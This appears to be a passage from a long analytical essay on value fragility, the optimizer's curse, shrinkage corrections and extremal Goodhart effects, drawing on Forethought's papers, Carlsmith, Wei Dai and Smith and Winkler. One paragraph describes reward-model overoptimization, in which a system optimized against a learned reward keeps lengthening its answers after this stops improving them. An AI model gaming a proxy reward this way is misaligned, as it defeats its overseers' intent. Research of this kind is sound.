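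A commenter on the follow-up doubted that simplicity was the right model, because the training data for a value function will be massive and the learned function may be about as complex as the information in that data. The commenter wrote that assuming otherwise seems unsafe when the worry is catastrophe.

### Errors that a training process produces

A training process defines its own measure over functions. Training the same network many times, each time with different random starting parameters and a different order of examples, produces a range of functions, some more often than others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* calls the resulting preference for simple functions a well-defined property of the learning setup. The network and the training method determine this distribution, so nobody has to choose a universal Turing machine to define it.

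According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), the standard practice of keeping a network's parameters small already favors functions with short programs. If that is right, the network's design plays the role of the universal machine. But a rough equivalence between small parameters and short programs would not determine the probability of catastrophe, since a ten-bit difference in program length was enough to change it completely.

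Simplicity also doesn't guarantee that a model is right. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory proves that a learner generalizes well if it chooses from a simple class of models. Recent explanations of neural networks appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, and no comparable proof supports them. Even the classical guarantee would not be enough here, because it covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, and an optimizer may select states from outside that source.

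To find out whether most of a training process's errors are disastrous, researchers would need to know how the trained proxies score the states an optimizer would pick and how good those states really are. In a simulated world, they could measure this directly by training 300 proxies, optimizing each one as hard as possible and counting the disasters. If there were none, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 percent. That figure would apply only to the simulated world, training data and optimizer they had used, and they cannot test for real disasters this way.

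Repeated training also reveals only the errors that vary from run to run. An error that comes from the data or the method, such as confusing means with ends, will appear every time. For the common method of learning rewards from people's choices, Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and choices that compare single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward for each state equals its long-run value plus a constant. Every training run then gives the same proxy, so the measure puts all its weight on one error.

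Whether that error is disastrous depends on the environment. In the three-state example, it leads to the worst possible result as long as the reward at the final goal is more than slightly above 1. The same error might do little harm in an environment where the agent could reach the goal often, or could not linger at the state before it. As Turner argued, we therefore need to know what the optimizer can do with the errors as well as how they are distributed.

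| Measure | Are most errors disastrous? | Assumption doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores at 1,000 of a million states, best state worth 0.9 | Yes, if a typical state is worthless | Errors at different states are unrelated |
| The same, but best state worth 1 | No, only about one in a thousand can be | No wrong score can exceed the best state's score |
| Independent true rewards, with a proxy that carries too little information | Yes, on average | One outcome's value says nothing about another's, and no outcome is easy to reach |
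| Independent rewards for groups of similar outcomes | Yes, if every group is hard to reach; otherwise the theorem leaves it open | Outcomes in a group are all possible or all impossible |
| Simplicity prior | Anywhere from almost none to almost all | The choice of universal Turing machine |
| Errors from a real training process | Unknown in general; certain in the three-state example | How the proxy scores the states the optimizer can reach |

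## How much of the claim comes from the shape of human values?

The choice of measure over errors can make disasters nearly universal or nearly absent, and so can the choice of true value function, even if the errors stay the same. Suppose that a good future has fifty features, such as friendship, freedom and discovery, and that some mistake leaves each of them at 90 percent of its ideal level. If value is the sum of the features, 90 percent of it remains, but if value is their product, only about 0.5 percent remains (0.9^50).

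A person whose values are soon satisfied may lose almost nothing if the future has somewhat less good in it than the ideal. Suppose value is *T*/(1 + *T*), where *T* is the total amount of good in the future, measured in star systems' worth. One star system's worth then has a value of 1/2, and no amount has a value above 1. If the ideal future fills 10^22 star systems, 90 percent of that amount is still worth practically 1.

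| Shape of the true value function | All fifty features at 90% | All fifty at 99% | One feature missing, the rest ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded and soon satisfied | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Proportional to the total | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| Product of the features | 0.5% | 60% | 0 |

### Fifty factors

If value is a product of several factors, losses in each factor compound. To keep half of the best possible value, each factor must reach about 87 percent of its ideal level when there are five factors, and 98.6 percent when there are fifty.

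A slightly wrong proxy may push some factors down and others up, however. Suppose value is the product of the fifty factors and a fixed budget is divided among them, as in the earlier example of happiness times beauty, so that equal shares are best. The proxy is also a product, but half of its exponents are 10 percent too high and the other half are 10 percent too low. The optimizer divides the budget in proportion to these exponents. It keeps 78 percent of the best value, because the extra spending on some factors makes up for most of the shortfall in the others. With errors of 20 percent it keeps 36 percent, and with errors of 50 percent, less than a tenth of 1 percent.

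So the collapse to 0.5 percent happens only if an error damages every factor with no offsetting gain. A mistake about what friendship, freedom and discovery are could do this, but a mistake about their relative importance would have to be much larger to do the same harm.

The number of factors also depends on how someone divides them. Health could be one factor at 90 percent, or it could be two, physical and mental health. If the two are each at 95 percent, their product is still about 90 percent, but if each is at 90 percent, the product falls to 81 percent. A longer list of factors therefore makes value more fragile only if the error in each one stays the same size as the list grows.

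### No Easy Eutopia

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines which moral views make a very good future hard to reach. Forethought is a research organization that studies the long-term future.

The essay puts futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. A future is worth 0.3 if a guarantee of it is as good as a 30 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of extinction. The essay calls a future worth more than 0.9 a eutopia and one worth more than 0.5 "mostly-great".

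Moorhouse and MacAskill then count the futures in which humanity survives, weighting each by its probability on the assumption that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about whatever is truly best. They call a moral view "fussy" if mostly-great futures are very rare on this measure, for instance below 1 percent, and "easygoing" if they are common. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

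It is not obvious that human values are fussy. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, at peace, with almost no suffering among animals or artificial minds. On a fussy view, this future could be worth less than a tenth of the best one, so a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary they posted for discussion, they admit that their own intuitions strongly favor the common-sense utopia, but they think those intuitions are wrong.

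Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, among other things, that a single flaw can spoil a rich and free society without anybody there noticing. Its people might treat digital minds as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. They might fill the world with blissful beings who have no autonomy, which is a tragedy if autonomy matters, or decline to, which is a vast waste if only pleasure matters. The population might be too small. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not say which answers are right, but they argue that whichever view is right, a society that follows a different one loses a great deal. Someone with easygoing values can reply that most of the answers are good enough, so the argument persuades only people who already feel that the differences are large.

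Their model treats the value of a future as the product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5 for any *N*, but the expected value of the future is 2^−*N*. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th is worth 0.48. If we take 0.48 as the best feasible value, only about 1.5 percent of futures reach half of it.

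Much of this result comes from assuming that the five factors are independent. If they always had the same score, because a society that reasons well about one moral question reasons well about all of them, each factor would still average 0.5, but the expected value of the future would rise from 0.03 to 0.17. The chance of a future worth more than 0.5 would rise from below 0.1 percent to 13 percent. Moorhouse pointed out the effect of correlation in the discussion of the summary. The model also has no futures worse than extinction. In a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he said that the essays left them out to keep the argument focused, and that such futures are neither negligible nor very unlikely.

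### Value in proportion to resources

The essay's second argument sorts moral views by how the maximum achievable value grows with available resources. Under a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources allow twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. The common-sense utopia, which is far smaller, would achieve almost none of it.

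The resources must also go to the right use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are far better than nearly all the others. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he would have made the trade. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

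MacAskill is more cautious in a later co-authored paper, Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). The paper argues that we can't infer fat tails from the claim that almost all possible uses of matter are worthless, because the likely uses may be very different from the possible ones. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. Arguing for value fragility by imagining a random arrangement of matter can involve the same mistake, because people and machines are not equally likely to build every arrangement.

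The paper also gives evidence against fat tails. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. In informal polls, MacAskill and his co-author found that people were generally unwilling to accept a 50 percent chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though a plain wish not to die may explain their answers. People also did not evolve to feel as much joy as possible, so the limits of human pleasure may be a poor guide to how much pleasure is possible. The paper reaches no conclusion about whether the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest.

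Even if human values are linear in resources, the future could be worth something between nearly nothing and nearly everything. Suppose several groups divide up the galaxies, and one group with 30 percent of them uses its share in the best way. On a linear view, the future is then worth about 30 percent of the maximum, provided the other groups do nothing terrible. Linear value makes a mostly-great future hard to reach, but any degree of partial success is still possible.

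### Value with a ceiling

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a few kinds of ceiling on value would let a civilization waste most of its resources and still come close to the maximum.

If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, it hardly matters to human choices. The universe is probably enormous and contains other civilizations, so anything humanity does changes the total only slightly. The value curve is nearly straight over such a small change, so a person with this view should act almost as if value were linear.

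The ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Everything then depends on how good and bad things combine. Let *f* be a function that rises toward a limit of 1, and suppose that the good in one common-sense utopia is enough to reach half of it. One option is to apply the function to goods and bads separately:

value = *f*(goods) − *f*(bads)

Suppose a civilization fills 10^22 star systems with good things, except for one part in 10^22, which is as bad as an equal amount of the rest is good. The good things add almost exactly 1 to the future's value, while the bad things, one star system's worth, subtract at least 0.5. The future then fails to be mostly-great because of a flaw too small for anyone to find. If bad things count for more than good ones, as many people think, an even smaller flaw is enough.

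The other option is to subtract first:

value = *f*(goods − bads)

This view is easygoing, because a future with a sizable share of bad things can still have a huge surplus of good. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it lets tiny changes make a huge difference to how good a future is. If a million galaxies of misery were balanced exactly by good elsewhere, the future would be worth nothing, the same as extinction, and adding one happy solar system would make it mostly-great.

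They have two further objections. Someone who cares only about humanity's own contribution may prefer actions that leave the universe as a whole with worse prospects. And if value has a low ceiling but no floor, human survival could be bad in expectation even if a terrible future is very unlikely. According to Forethought's later paper, if the common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, the worst possible future is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good, so even a one in 10^22 chance of it would be enough. Adding a floor creates a different problem, because someone who believed in one would accept vastly more suffering in an already terrible world for a small chance of a little happiness.

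These objections are reasons to doubt that easygoing views are correct, not that people hold them. If human values are whatever people care about on reflection, then a widespread, slightly untidy preference for something like the common-sense utopia would make the target wide, whatever its consequences in a universe full of misery.

### Replies and alternatives

Replying to the summary, the researcher Carl Shulman accepted the model of many factors for the sake of argument but drew a different practical lesson, that efforts matter far more in worlds where value is robust and a good process would get nearly all of it. If value is the product of a great many factors, improving one still leaves the others wrong. The future might rise from 10^−10 of the best value to 10^−9, a tenfold gain that leaves nearly everything lost. MacAskill answered that this is right for a hundred factors but perhaps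 not for five, since society might already have got four of them right. He also warned against assuming that the best future is worth equally much on every moral theory.

That warning matters for anyone who is unsure which shape is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone with equal credence in three views: an unbounded one, on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future, and two bounded ones, on which it is worth 0.8. The average is 0.53. This assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. If the difference between extinction and the common-sense utopia is the same instead, the best future is 10,000 times as good as that utopia on the unbounded view, and the utopia's average value falls to about 0.0003 of the best future's. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first method because it would give the unbounded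 view less weight if astronomers discovered that the universe was larger. They lean toward methods that give unbounded views more influence, which favors fussiness.

Another commenter, OscarD, proposed an easygoing view that avoids tipping the scale by multiplying the average welfare of individuals by a function of population that levels off. In the example of balanced misery, average welfare is almost zero, and one more happy solar system barely changes it. MacAskill agreed this was an improvement and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. But MacAskill thought the view would still have to apply only to humanity's contribution, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look good in expectation.

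MacAskill has since developed a bounded view with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, presented in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). On this view, the value of a life or experience depends partly on how many similar ones already exist. Near-duplicates add less and less, so total achievable value has an upper limit, according to Forethought's summary. An optimizer that replayed one perfect experience forever, much like the mind without boredom in Yudkowsky's example, would soon stop adding value. A future needs great variety to come near the limit, and how hard that is depends on how much variety a civilization would produce without aiming for it. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises the old difficulty about bad futures. If the badness of repeated suffering also levels off, a billion tortured lives could be as bad as a trillion, and if it does not, tiny chances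 of immense suffering dominate every decision.

A fussy verdict is also easy to misread. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse pointed out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one need not be barren. The common-sense utopia may be such a future, and everyone in it would still be happy. A universe of paperclips, by contrast, is hardly better than extinction. Both lose nearly all of the achievable value, but only the paperclip universe has "almost nothing of worth" in Yudkowsky's sense. Results like those of *No Easy Eutopia* therefore support his claim less than they appear to.

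A narrow target can still be a likely one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion essay, notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them.

### Complex values and simple futures

People often infer that value is fragile from its complexity, since complex values have many parts to get wrong. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), the computer engineer Wei Dai distinguished the complexity of a set of values from the complexity of the future they lead to. Dai imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a desire to fill the universe with matter arranged for maximum pleasure, which matters to him far more than all the rest. As long as he cannot do this, he behaves almost like anyone else. A superintelligence that inherited his values exactly would build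 a very simple universe.

Dai suspected that people may be a little like the alien. Modest resources satisfy most human desires, and perhaps only a few would still benefit from more when a whole galaxy is available. Those few would then determine most of the value of a large future. Suppose forty values are worth at most 1 each and a forty-first adds 1 for every star system devoted to it. With 10^22 star systems, an optimizer given only the forty-first value would lose at most 40 units out of about 10^22, while one given only the other forty would get just those 40 units.

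In this case, an optimizer can usually omit any of the forty values with little loss, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky's examples suggest, but it would lose nearly everything if it were wrong about what the growing value is. Dai added that this holds only if the values add together. If the forty multiply the forty-first, as they would if pleasure were worthless without freedom, an optimizer that omits any of them can again lose everything. Dai was unsure whether human values have this structure and knew of no easy way to find out.

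### Differences between people

Whatever shape human values have, no two people have exactly the same ones. Carlsmith points out that the argument from extremal Goodhart, as people usually state it, applies to any two value functions that differ, however slightly. If the argument is sound, it applies to two neighbors as well as to a person and a machine.

Carlsmith borrows an image from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for several stops and then end in different cities. Moral theories likewise agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, since people built them to fit such cases, but they give very different accounts of an ideal universe. He suspects that even people who agree that only pleasure matters might end up with slightly different conceptions of the best pleasure, and that each might fill the galaxies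 with something the others find worthless. Many people also care most about themselves and their families, and two thorough egoists want different things from the start.

Anyone who accepts the argument has to conclude that most people's ideal futures are nearly worthless to most others. A person's own values change after a book, a love affair or an illness, so by the same reasoning nobody should trust their future self with the universe either. Carlsmith takes this reasoning to the conclusion that only one person's present self can be trusted, but he neither endorses that conclusion nor attributes it to Yudkowsky.

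The second response is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, so the remaining differences would be too small to matter. But it is hard to explain why this would happen to people and not to machines. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not values, so a reflecting AI could drift toward any of countless consistent sets of values. Carlsmith asks what stops the same thing from happening to humans, who also have many conflicting impulses. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that if the target is very narrow, shared human preferences are too weak to bring everyone to it, and only something like a decisive moral argument could. Such an argument might well move aliens and AIs too, so Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more likely that nearly everyone converges, or nearly no one, than that only humans do. Their reasoning depends on the target being narrow.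 If human values are easygoing, people need to agree only roughly, and a shared biology might be enough for that.

The remaining response is to treat the conclusion as evidence against the argument. Carlsmith thinks a great many people, given control of the future, would do far better than paperclips. If so, small differences in values do not generally destroy everything, and he suggests that working out why could also show where talk of fragility misleads people about AI. One possible explanation, based on the earlier examples, is that two people who care about the same things in slightly different proportions lose little by living in each other's ideal worlds, at least if there are diminishing returns. But someone who gives no weight to something another person finds indispensable can ruin that person's future. Satiable values may also help make people safe for one another, though Carlsmith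 notes that if they do, we should ask whether an AI's values could be made satiable too.

The strength of this response depends on where our confidence in other people comes from. Ordinary life gives plenty of evidence that people with different values can share a town, but everyone in a town has limited power and must put up with the others. Nobody has seen what happens when one person's values are made fully consistent and applied to every galaxy within reach.

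## What is the optimizer's curse, and why can it be corrected?

A missing feature and a wrong weight are systematic errors, which mislead an optimizer the same way every time. Random errors can also mislead it, even when they are as likely to make an option look too bad as too good. An option can have the highest score because it is good, because its score is too high, or both, so an optimizer that always picks the highest-scoring option tends to pick overrated ones.

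*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this tendency in the context of decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several plans and recommend the one with the highest estimate. An executive who keeps following such advice should expect results to fall short of the estimates on average, even if the analysts are not biased toward optimism.

Others had noticed parts of this before. In 1971, petroleum engineers described a related effect, now called the winner's curse, in which the company that wins an auction for drilling rights is often the one that most overestimated the oil. K. C. Brown noted in 1974 that the investment projects firms adopt will look overestimated, because firms drop the projects with low estimates. In 1984, J. R. Harrison and James March named the difference between a decision's actual and estimated value "postdecision surprise". Stefan Linder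 reviewed 35 studies published between 1954 and 2002 and found that over-optimism seems to be a problem in forecasts for capital projects. This fits the optimizer's curse but does not prove that selection is the cause, since forecasters may also be hopeful or inflate their figures to get a project approved.

### Why unbiased estimates disappoint

An estimate is unbiased if its errors would average zero over many attempts to estimate the same option. Let *U* be the estimate and *V* the true value, let "pick" be the option with the highest estimate, and let "best" be the option with the highest true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the pick disappoints:

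1. *V*(pick) ≤ *V*(best), because no option is better than the best one.
2. *U*(pick) ≥ *U*(best), because the pick has the highest estimate.

Together these lines give

*U*(pick) − *V*(pick) ≥ *U*(best) − *V*(best)

The right side is the error in the estimate of the best option. Which option is best does not depend on the estimates, so this error averages zero. The left side is the disappointment, so the average disappointment is at least zero, and it is exactly zero only if the best option gets the highest estimate every time.

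*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the highest of several numbers is at least as high as the highest of their averages. It also relates the curse to overfitting in machine learning, where a model chosen because it fits the training data best will usually look better on those data than on new data.

Smith and Winkler calculated how large the disappointment can be. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

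The average disappointment is largest when the true values are equal, because the errors alone then determine the choice. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision-maker picks the best one 73 percent of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07. The 2006 article gave disappointments of 0.22 and 0.00 for these two cases. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler traced the mistake to their simulation and reported that the disappointment is substantially larger, and shrinks more slowly as the true values move apart, than they had first thought.

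Errors that all the options share do less harm. Suppose analysts compare several ways to develop an oil field and use the same estimate of how much oil it contains. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but no plan gains an advantage over the others. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is too high or too low by a fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, so the chosen option usually looks better than it is. If the errors are always identical, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment is zero.

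### A hundred options

In most real decisions, the options differ in value and the estimates contain some information about the differences. Suppose there are 100 options whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution.

The highest of the 100 estimates averages about 3.55, but the option with that estimate is worth only about 1.77 on average. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, and the two vary equally, so on average half of a high estimate is error. The best of the 100 options is worth about 2.51 on average, so the decision-maker gets about 71 percent of the value available.

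| Number of options | Highest estimate | True value of the chosen option | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Comparing 10,000 options instead of 10 increases the disappointment, and the regret (the difference between the last two columns) grows from 0.45 to 1.13. But the chosen option is also two and a half times as good, and it is still worth 71 percent of the best one.

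### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior distribution, which describes how the true values of such options vary before anyone sees the estimates. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the average true value of an option with that estimate. If the true values and the errors are independent and normal, the result is

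corrected estimate = *m* + *k*(*U* − *m*), where *k* = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here *m* is the average true value, and τ² and σ² are the variances (squared standard deviations) of the true values and the errors. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it pulls every estimate toward the prior mean, *m*. In the example of 100 options, *m* is 0 and *k* is one half, so the top estimate of 3.55 becomes 1.77, which is what the chosen option is worth on average.

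If the prior and the error distribution are correct, choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate does not bring the optimizer's curse back. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction to Smith and Winkler's article, objected that it might, because the adjustment only produces a new batch of estimates. But the original estimates are unbiased given the true values, which the decision-maker doesn't know, while the corrected estimates are unbiased given the original estimates, which the decision-maker does know. Since the choice depends only on the original estimates, learning which option came out on top adds no information about its value.

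When every option has the same prior and the same error variance, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged. The decision-maker picks the same option but expects less from it, which matters if the estimate determines a budget or a promise to investors.

Shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as before. Option A has an estimate of 2 with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5, and option B has an estimate of 3 with an error whose standard deviation is 2. For A, *k* is 0.8 and the corrected estimate is 1.6, while for B, *k* is 0.2 and the corrected estimate is 0.6. The correction puts A ahead because B's estimate is much less reliable. For this reason, titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you*, an introduction for people choosing among charities, warns that picking the highest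 estimate favors the more uncertain options.

Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated the effect with a puzzle. Ten boxes of gold coins each have a label estimating the number of coins inside. One label, 50, is accurate. Each of the other nine is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labeled 60 looks best, but each of these nine boxes holds 45 coins.

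A player could have avoided that box without knowing its contents. The difference between two such rolls has a variance of 66.5, and the nine labels have a variance of about 71.5. That leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so *k* is about 5/71.5, or 0.07. Shrinking the label 60 toward the labels' average of 48.6 gives about 49.4, so the player should take the box with 50. This method, which estimates the prior from the options themselves, is a simple kind of hierarchical modeling.

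### Regressional Goodhart

The optimizer's curse arises under regressional Goodhart, with the estimate as the proxy and the true value as the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the proxy equals the goal plus normal noise, as in the example of 100 options. They call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental Goodhart effect and write that "it cannot be avoided", because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the highest scores. Shrinkage is consistent with this because it removes the disappointment but not the regret. The chosen option is still worth 1.77, while the best one is worth 2.51, and only better information about the options can close that gap.

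The effect is mild because true value keeps rising with the estimate. In the example of 100 options, true value rises by half a point on average for each extra point of estimate, whether the estimate goes from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 6. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart shouldn't count as Goodhart's law at all, because the proxy was always an imperfect guide and gets no worse when someone selects for high scores.

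The counting claim in extremal Goodhart, that most of the highest-scoring states are bad, is false in this model. Among options with an estimate of 3.55, true values average 1.77 with a standard deviation of 0.71. About 0.6 percent of these options are worse than the average of all options, and this share falls as the estimate rises.

Here the error is added to the true value, so a high score is always some evidence of a good option. In the earlier example, where 1,000 of a million states had random scores, the random score replaced the true value entirely, so a state with a wrong score of 0.95 was no better on average than any other state.

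A mild effect can still lose most of the available value. In the normal model, the decision-maker gets a fraction √*k* of the best option's value, where √*k* is the correlation between the proxy and true value. If true values have a standard deviation of 1 and errors have a standard deviation of 10, the top estimate among 100 options averages about 25, and that option is worth about 0.25 on average, or 10 percent of the best option's value. This is still better than choosing at random, which averages 0, and searching through more options would improve it.

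### What the correction needs

How well shrinkage corrects an estimate depends on how accurate the prior is. If the analyst in the example of 100 options assumes an average true value of 0, but the real average is 2, the top estimate averages 5.55. The analyst shrinks it to 2.77, although the chosen option's true value averages 3.77. If the real average is 0 but the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of the assumed 1, the analyst shrinks too little. The corrected estimate of the chosen option then averages 1.40 and its true value only 0.56, so more than a third of the original disappointment remains.

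In both cases the analyst still picks the same option, because all the errors have the same variance. But the choice between A and B depends on the prior. If true values had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1, the corrected estimates would be about 1.97 for A and 2.4 for B, and B would become the better choice.

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, address this problem at Meta, where researchers may use the same online experiment to select a treatment and measure its effect. They warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, perhaps especially when selection is involved. Their method gives each experiment its own degree of shrinkage, so that a poor prior does less damage. Simulations in the 2026 version of the paper compare the method with uncorrected estimates and with ordinary shrinkage. Ordinary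 shrinkage performs best when its prior is exactly right, even if the experiments are very noisy. As the true effects move away from the prior mean, it shrinks too much and performs worse. The new method outperforms the uncorrected estimates throughout, but ordinary shrinkage beats it when the true effects are small.

The correction also requires knowing how large the errors are. Suppose that half of a set of options have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the other half have errors with a standard deviation of 3, and nobody knows which are which. True values are again standard normal. Options with an estimate of 2 are then worth about 0.78 on average, but options with an estimate of 4 are worth only about 0.43, because 99 percent of them come from the half with larger errors. Someone who knows about the two kinds of error can therefore choose an option estimated at 2, but someone who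 assumes that all the errors have the same standard deviation will shrink both estimates by the same proportion and choose one estimated at 4.

Finally, the relation between estimate and true value has to be the same among the highest scores as elsewhere. The doctor who judged a medicine by the rule 10*d* predicted a benefit of 200 from a dose of 20, when the true benefit was −200. Halving every prediction still gives that dose a benefit of 100, which is far too high, and leaves it at the top of the ranking. A constant *k* also fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, because a very high estimate is then almost entirely error.

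In the limiting case, a proxy contains no information about the states with extreme scores, so the right value of *k* for those states is 0 and their corrected estimates all equal the prior mean. Carlsmith's sketch of an argument for value fragility uses the average value of a random point in the space as the best guess about an optimized future, which amounts to shrinkage of this kind.

### When there is no prior

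An oil company can base its prior on thousands of past wells, but people often choose between options that have no track record. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that the data needed for a Bayesian correction usually don't exist when people compare charitable causes. Ben-Haim likewise asks in his lecture notes where the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

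One answer is that leaving the estimates uncorrected also assumes a prior. It sets *k* to 1, which is right only if the true values vary enormously compared with the errors. Someone who knows nothing about a new kind of project has little reason to believe that. A vague guess that most such projects accomplish little may be a better prior.

The critic can reply that ignorance doesn't have to be represented by a probability distribution, and that an invented prior looks more precise than it is. But a decision may not require an exact prior. If the prior mean is 0, option A beats option B whenever the standard deviation of true values is below about 2.7. The decision-maker only has to judge whether the standard deviation could plausibly be larger than that. If reasonable priors put it on both sides of 2.7, the estimates don't settle the choice.

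Ben-Haim's alternative doesn't need a prior. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be furthest off, relative to its typical error, without the true value falling below that minimum. Suppose option A has an estimate of 2 and a typical error of 0.5, while option B has an estimate of 3 and a typical error of 2. If the minimum is 1, A's estimate can be too high by two typical errors and A will still be acceptable, while B's can be too high by only one, so A is the safer choice. If the minimum is 2, A has no margin and B is preferable. The rule still requires a rough idea of how large the errors are, and its answer depends on the minimum the decision-maker needs.

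Another way to correct the estimate without a prior is to evaluate the chosen option a second time. In the 100-option example, a fresh estimate of the winner would average 1.77, because the new error played no part in the selection. This works only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, which they are not when the doctor applies the same rule to a dose of 20 a second time and gets 200 again.

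## When are most of the highest-scoring states bad?

Shrinkage corrects an estimate only if the estimate relates to true value in the same way at every score. In extremal Goodhart, that relation changes near the top. This can happen because the highest-scoring states lie outside the range where the proxy tracked value, or because the proxy's errors vary so much in size that the highest scores come almost entirely from error. Neither mechanism is enough to conclude that most high-scoring states are bad, because that also depends on how many states were good to begin with.

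### Base rates

Suppose there are 10^12 possible states and a million of them are good. Every good state scores high on the proxy, and so does one in 10,000 of the others. About a hundred million bad states then score high, so 99 percent of the high scorers are bad, even though the proxy misclassifies only 0.01 percent of all states.

Now suppose instead that one state in ten is good. The same proxy gives high scores to 100 billion good states and about 90 million others, so more than 99.9 percent of the high scorers are good. The same arithmetic applies to medical testing, where most positive results for a rare disease can be false even if the test is accurate.

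In general,

odds that a high scorer is good = odds that any state is good × *R(c)*

where *R(c)* is the probability that a good state scores at least *c*, divided by the probability that a bad state does. In both examples *R* is 10,000, so most high scorers are bad only if bad states outnumber good ones by more than 10,000 to 1. They surely do if the base distribution is a random arrangement of matter. They may not if it is the set of plans that people would seriously propose.

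Raising the threshold can change the high scorers from mostly bad to mostly good. Suppose that in the first example a stricter threshold admits half of the good states and only one in a hundred million of the others. The high scorers are then 500,000 good states and 10,000 bad ones, so 98 percent are good. If *R* grows without limit as the threshold rises, good states eventually outnumber bad ones among the high scorers, however rare they are overall. The "most" version of extremal Goodhart therefore needs a reason for *R* to stop growing or to fall.

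### Outside the familiar range

One reason is a change of regime. The medicine's true benefit at dose *d* is 10*d* − *d*², but the doctor predicts 10*d*. Suppose the base distribution spreads doses evenly between 0 and 20. Half of all doses are then harmful, namely those above 10. Among doses with a predicted benefit of at least 50, two thirds are harmful, and among those with a predicted benefit of at least 100, all are. Here *R* falls to zero, and no base rate can make up for that. The base distribution only determines whether such doses occur at all.

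Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the same failure in reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict how people would rate an answer. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length always helps, and a system optimized against it will keep lengthening its answers after this stops improving them. In their experiments, the measure of true quality rose and then fell as optimization continued, and they expect this mechanism to be the main cause of that pattern.

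The link can break without doing harm. If the medicine's true benefit were 10*d* + *d*², the doctor's rule would be just as wrong at a dose of 20, but the patient would do better than predicted. People who expect the break to do harm are also assuming either that most things are good only in moderation or that good states are rare, so that losing track of value leads to a worthless state.

### Heavy-tailed error

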